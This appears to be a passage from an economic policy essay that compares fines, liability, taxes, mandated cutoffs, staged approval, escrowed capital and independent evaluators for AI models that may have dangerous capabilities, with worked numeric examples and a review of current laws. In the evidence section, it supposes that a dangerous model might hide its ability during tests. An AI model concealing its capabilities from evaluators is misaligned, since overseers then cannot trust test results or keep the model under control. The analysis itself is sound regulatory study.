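The EU's AI Act usually caps fines for large providers of general-purpose models at 3% of revenue, which is $1.5bn for a company that takes in $50bn a year. A fine of that size is two and a half times what an over-designation costs the developer, but it barely moves the cutoff because the developer pays it only if the capability is present. At a probability of 5%, the fine adds $75m to the developer's expected loss, while leaving the model undesignated saves it $320m.

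The same $1.5bn would be enough to deter the developer if it were owed for breaking a rule. Suppose the law mandates a cutoff of 1.96% and fines any developer that releases a model above it without a designation, whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous. Disobeying saves the developer at most $0.49bn, so the fine deters it if the regulator catches a third of violations. But to impose the fine, the regulator must prove what probability the evidence supported.

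A developer can be charged for a miss only if someone discovers it. Like damages, the charge has to grow as detection becomes less likely, and at some point the developer can't pay it.

The subsidy has the opposite problem, since somebody has to show that the capability was absent. It also costs taxpayers an expected $475m for each designated model with a 5% probability of having the capability. And it can lead developers to designate too many models. If restricting an unpopular model costs its developer only $0.3bn, the developer gains $0.2bn if the designation is mistaken, and will designate the model however safe it seems.

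The government could avoid waiting for a miss by collecting a tax when a model is released without designation. The tax would be p × $25bn, or $1.25bn at a probability of 5%. This gives the same cutoff as the $25bn charge, and a later bankruptcy can't reduce it, but the government needs its own estimate of p. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, notes that liability doesn't require the state to estimate expected harm, whereas a tax applies even to companies that would have escaped suit. He favors using liability fully and adding a tax only to cover suits that never happen. If liability alone made the developer expect to lose $10bn from a miss, the tax in the running case would be p × $20bn.

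### Prices and quantities

In 1974, Martin Weitzman asked whether a regulator that is unsure of companies' costs should set a price, such as a tax, or fix a quantity. With a price, each company can adjust to its own costs, but the regulator can't be sure how much protection it will get. With a fixed quantity, the regulator knows how much protection it will get, but that protection may cost far too much. In Guerreiro and colleagues' summary of his result, fixing the quantity is better when marginal costs are flatter than marginal benefits, because a small error in the price then causes a large error in the quantity.

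If both schedules are straight lines, the advantage of a price over a quantity is

σ²(m − k)/(2m²)

Let m be the slope at which the marginal cost of protection rises, k the slope at which its marginal benefit falls, and σ² the variance of the regulator's error about costs. If k is three times m, a price is worse than a mandated cutoff by σ²/m. If m is three times k, a price is better by σ²/(3m). In this basic version, uncertainty about the benefits doesn't affect the choice, because it causes the same loss under both.

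The case for a mandate is stronger when the harm curve is steep, meaning that a little less protection makes each further miss much worse. A large harm is not enough by itself. If every missed capability does $50bn of damage, however many others are missed, the curve is high but flat. Suppose that security teams can repair 100 serious flaws a month, and that attackers with undesignated models find 90. A tax set slightly too low might raise that to 110, leaving flaws open in systems that everybody uses, so a limit is safer. A tax would do better for routine fraud, where each additional attack does about as much damage as the last, because the developers for which safeguards are most expensive could pay the tax instead of adding them.

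### Taxes when developer and regulator disagree

Weitzman's regulator is unsure about costs, whereas in Guerreiro and colleagues' model the regulator and the developer disagree about the harm, and the regulator cannot observe what the developer believes. In the first of the model's two periods, the developer either releases its algorithm to everybody or tests it on a limited number of users. A larger test is more likely to produce information. In the second period, the developer either releases the algorithm widely or withdraws it.

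A tax equal to the realised harm gives the best outcome if everyone holds the same beliefs, but an optimistic developer expects to pay less than the regulator intends. In the running case, a $25bn charge is too small to make a developer that puts the probability of danger at 1% designate the capability as dangerous. The charge would have to exceed $54bn. No charge for a miss would influence a developer that is certain its model is safe.

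A tax on expected harm uses the regulator's estimate of that harm. But Guerreiro and colleagues show that the ideal tax also depends on the developer's beliefs about its own exposure and about what testing will reveal. The tax should be higher for optimistic developers, so every developer would claim to be pessimistic, and Guerreiro and colleagues therefore call it impractical.

They would instead have the regulator limit the number of users in the first period, look at the results, and then approve the algorithm or order its withdrawal. In their model this gives the best outcome without anyone knowing the developer's beliefs. The limit matters because testing on the public exposes people to harm. The best number of test users is

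κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α))

up to a maximum of κ, the number at which the test is certain to produce information. N is the population, Λ is the ratio of the expected benefit of information to the cost of exposing one more user, and α, which is below 1, describes how the chance of learning grows with the size of the test. The developer's Λ is higher than society's because it ignores most of the harm. If α is one-half and the developer's Λ is twice society's, it will want to test on four times as many people.

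In the same model, taxes fail only in setting the size of the test, and only if they have to be a fixed amount per licence. A simple tax gets the second-period decision right if the regulator charges nothing when release is beneficial and takes the whole price when it is harmful. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a tax confiscating the revenue of any developer that departs from the best plan would do as well as regulation, but such a tax is effectively a ban. In the running case, a tax of p × $25bn based on the regulator's own p also works tolerably well. Even a developer certain its model was safe would designate once the regulator's estimate reached 2.4%.

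Limited liability strengthens the case for an approval rule. If a tax can't exceed the period's sales, taxes on realised harm fail in both periods, even when everyone agrees about the risk. Taxes on expected harm still lead to the right decision about the final release, but not about the test. The approval rule still works for both.

All these results measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so they assume that the regulator is right when it disagrees with the developer. They also assume that everyone sees the test results and that the developer can reverse a release. If the developer can't, as with a model that anyone can download, the regulator has to allow or forbid the release at the start.

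### Approval, withdrawal and liability over time

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) also studies testing before and after a product reaches the market. The product is either good or bad, and evidence about which accumulates gradually. A planner who counts everyone's interests abandons the product if the probability that it is good falls too low, and introduces it once that probability is high enough. After introduction, the planner withdraws it only if the probability falls below a third level, which is no higher than the level for introduction.

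A product needs stronger evidence to enter the market than to stay there, because a product in use produces both benefits and further evidence, and withdrawal is assumed to be final. For example, a regulator might require 99% confidence that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability before allowing its release without safeguards, but require safeguards later only if confidence fell below 97%.

The company pays for the tests and earns the same income whether the product is good or bad, so if left alone it would introduce the product at once and never withdraw it. A regulator gets the best outcome by making the company pay for all the harm, provided the company collects all the benefits of a good product. If it can't collect some of them, damages should be less than the full harm, because full damages would discourage useful products.

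Damages that produce the right withdrawal decision still give the company too little reason to test, and the $25bn charge has the same defect. The charge gives the developer the right cutoff by making it bear 60% of both losses, so information is worth only 60% as much to the developer as to society. At a probability of 5%, a perfect test is worth $0.57bn to the developer and $0.95bn to society. If the test cost $0.7bn, the developer would designate the capability as dangerous without running it.

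Henry and colleagues then let a regulator set the standards for approval and withdrawal, while the company decides how long to keep testing. If the benefits the company doesn't collect are small, it tests for too long, because it profits from approval even when the product is bad. The regulator should then keep the ideal standards and add some liability. If those benefits are large, the company gives up too early, and the regulator should drop liability and make both standards more lenient.

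The advice to drop liability for the second group depends on a regulator that sees every test result and can order a withdrawal in time. That may be realistic for a cyber model on the developer's own servers, but it is much less so for a model that has already helped somebody make a virus. The evidence that users value AI tools at many times what they pay might seem to put AI in the second group, but it does not justify dropping liability on its own.

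### Capital posted before release

For a race in which a catastrophe would ruin both players, Tan proposes requiring the leader to post capital in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond before deploying. Only the leader can lose this money, so unlike the catastrophe itself, it affects the choice between going first and waiting.

Let π be the probability that the system is safe, I the cost of deployment, D each player's loss from a catastrophe and K the posted capital. If the winner takes everything, a player deploys once the prize is worth at least

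[I + (1 − π)K]/π

Counting both players' losses, deployment is worthwhile only if the prize is at least [I + 2(1 − π)D]/π. A player's own minimum equals this when the posted capital, K, is 2D. Suppose that π is 90%, I is $10bn and D is $100bn. Without posted capital, a player deploys for a prize of about $11bn, although the prize should be at least about $33bn. Posting $200bn raises the player's minimum to that level, while posting $50bn raises it only to about $17bn.

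Tan concedes that nobody could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin, and recommends the rule mainly for disasters that people would survive. A player might also forfeit the deposit willingly if winning brought lasting dominance, so Tan proposes sharing the prize as well. In this example, guaranteeing the loser a third of the prize would have the same effect as the $200bn deposit.

Tan describes a rule under which the leader loses the capital whenever it deploys without independent safety certification, even if nothing goes wrong, but the formula assumes it loses the capital only if the system proves unsafe. Under the rule as described, the deposit need only be 2(1 − π)D, or $20bn in the example, which a large developer could afford. As with the $1.5bn fine, a penalty that is certain to follow from skipping a required step can be much smaller than one that follows only if there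 is a disaster. But a developer that obtains a certificate gets its money back, so safety then depends on how good the certifier's tests are.

### How a strict cutoff can reward not looking

Developers mostly run their own tests and choose the tools, the number of attempts and the version of the model. A mandated cutoff gives them a reason to choose conditions that keep the model's score below it.

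Suppose a model has a 1.5% chance of being dangerous, just below the mandated cutoff of 1.96%, and the test that is right 80% of the time is available. An alarm would raise the probability to 5.7%, and a clean result would lower it to 0.4%. The table gives the value of this test under each rule, before subtracting the test's cost.

| Rule | Value of the test to the developer |
|---|---|
| No rule | $0 |
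| $1.5bn fine for a miss | $0 |
| Mandated cutoff of 1.96% | −$58m |
| $0.5bn subsidy for a mistaken designation | $40m |
| Extra $25bn charge for a miss | $242m |

The test is worth $403m to society. With no rule, the developer would ignore an alarm, so the test is worth nothing to it. Under the mandate, the test harms the developer, because an alarm forces it to accept safeguards it doesn't want at 5.7%, so it would refuse even a free test. All three main instruments give the same cutoff, but if the test costs $100m, only the $25bn charge leads the developer to run it.

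A developer can also run many tests and report few of the results. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi 2020) studies regulators who depend on companies for evidence that is expensive to produce and easy to report selectively. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous and the developer reports one clean result from the 80% test. The probability seems to fall to 1.3%, below the mandated cutoff. If the developer had run three independent versions of the test and reported one that came out clean, the correct probability would be 2.5%.

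### Minimum evidence and independent evaluators

A regulator can reverse the incentive by deciding what happens when evidence is missing. Suppose it presumes that every new frontier model has a 10% chance of being dangerous until tests lower that figure below 1.96%. Without adequate tests, the developer has to designate, at an expected cost of $0.54bn. Passing the 80% test isn't enough, because it only lowers the probability to 2.7%. Passing a test that is right 95% of the time would lower it to 0.6%. Such a test would be worth about $0.49bn to the developer, which therefore has a reason to look for one.

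This rule works only if someone other than the developer checks the test's accuracy on a reference model. Otherwise the developer can claim whatever accuracy it needs. The presumption should also cover only models more capable than those already in wide use, or it will burden harmless software such as spelling checkers. And if a dangerous model has a 20% chance of hiding its ability, no test of this kind will satisfy the rule, so every model will be designated dangerous and developers will have little reason to keep testing.

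Regulators must also decide how precisely to specify the evidence. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends starting mostly with broad principles, under close supervision by regulators and third parties, and adding specific rules as knowledge improves. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. A developer could satisfy a requirement for 777 prompts with 777 easy ones. A duty to test as hard as a competent attacker would is harder to evade, but also harder to enforce. I would define the minimum as the share of dangerous reference models that a test must catch, because this leaves developers free to improve their methods and gives inspectors a number to check.

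Independent evaluators choose the tests instead of the developer, but the developer keeps some influence if it hires them, because an evaluator that often finds dangers may lose clients. A regulator could instead assign the evaluators and pay them from a levy on all developers. The evaluators would also need the tools and access that an attacker might have, including a version of the model without its usual refusals.

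Independence can create the opposite bias. Malladi finds that a regulator whom others will judge in hindsight limits or delays approval, even when no new information is coming. Evaluators would face the same pressure, because the public seldom notices the harm from needless restrictions. If wrongly declaring a capability dangerous damages an evaluator's reputation only a thousandth as much as missing a dangerous one, the evaluator will set its own cutoff at a probability of about 0.1%. It would be better for evaluators to report a probability and for the law or the regulator to set the cutoff.

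### When the regulator has H or L wrong

Whoever sets the cutoff has to estimate H and L, and the estimates in the epidemic example varied by factors of ten or more. Suppose the true values are those of the running case. A regulator that estimates H at $5bn will mandate a cutoff of 16.7%, which changes nothing because the developer already designates at 10.7%. A regulator that estimates H at $500bn will mandate a cutoff of 0.2%.

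The excessively strict rule costs at most $0.9bn a model, while having no rule can cost nearly $4.5bn. But the totals depend on how many models fall in each range. Designating a model with a 1% probability wastes $0.49bn in expectation, and failing to designate one with a 5% probability loses $1.55bn. If developers release more than about three models at 1% for each one at 5%, the excessively strict rule does more harm than having no rule.

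Errors about L can be worse. If restricting a harmless model would really cost society $10bn, perhaps because it delays medical research, the correct cutoff is 16.7%. A mandated cutoff of 1.96% would then force a designation when the probability of danger is 5%, for an expected loss of $7bn. Under the $25bn charge, the developer's cutoff adjusts without any change to the charge. If the developer still bears 60% of the loss, an over-designation costs it $6bn, and its cutoff rises to 6/36, which is also 16.7%. This adjustment is the main advantage of a charge over a mandate when the regulator knows little about a model's benefits.

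A regulator that sets one cutoff for all models will be wrong about particular ones, even if it is right on average. In Shavell's model, the best uniform standard suits a company with the average risk, so safer companies take too much care and more dangerous ones too little. Suppose H is $5bn for one model and $95bn for another. A cutoff of 1.96% suits their average. If the first model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, requiring a designation wastes $0.7bn. If the second has a 1.5% chance, not requiring one loses $0.44bn. Separate cutoffs for biological, cyber and other capabilities would reduce such errors if the regulator knows enough to tell the categories apart.

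### What current rules specify

The main laws on frontier AI define how severe a harm must be or what procedures a developer must follow, but they let the developer set the cutoff.

| Rule | Severity | Procedure | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1bn of damage | Publish a safety framework and follow it | A "foreseeable and material" risk, with no number |
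| Illinois audit law | — | Independent audits every year | No number |
| EU AI Act | "Systemic risk", with no casualty figure | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report serious incidents | No number |
| Anthropic's proposed federal bill | The same figures as SB 53 | The government asks a judge to suspend a model | — |

California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, again without putting a number on that risk. Negotiations with the governor then brought the act closer to California's law.

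A developer could comply with a law like California's while setting its own cutoff at 10.7%, as long as it described its method in a published framework and followed it. The law would then enforce the private cutoff. Its penalties would also be too small to enforce a stricter one. California's maximum is $1m for each violation, whereas a developer in the running case can save up to $490m by ignoring a mandated cutoff of 1.96%. The EU's fine of 3% of turnover would be enough to make a large developer comply if it applied to breaking a mandated cutoff and the regulator caught violations often enough.

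Legislators who don't trust their own estimates of H and L could require each developer to publish its cutoff and the probability it assigned to each capability. This would be a smaller step than mandating a cutoff, and auditors could check whether each developer's decisions matched the cutoff it published.
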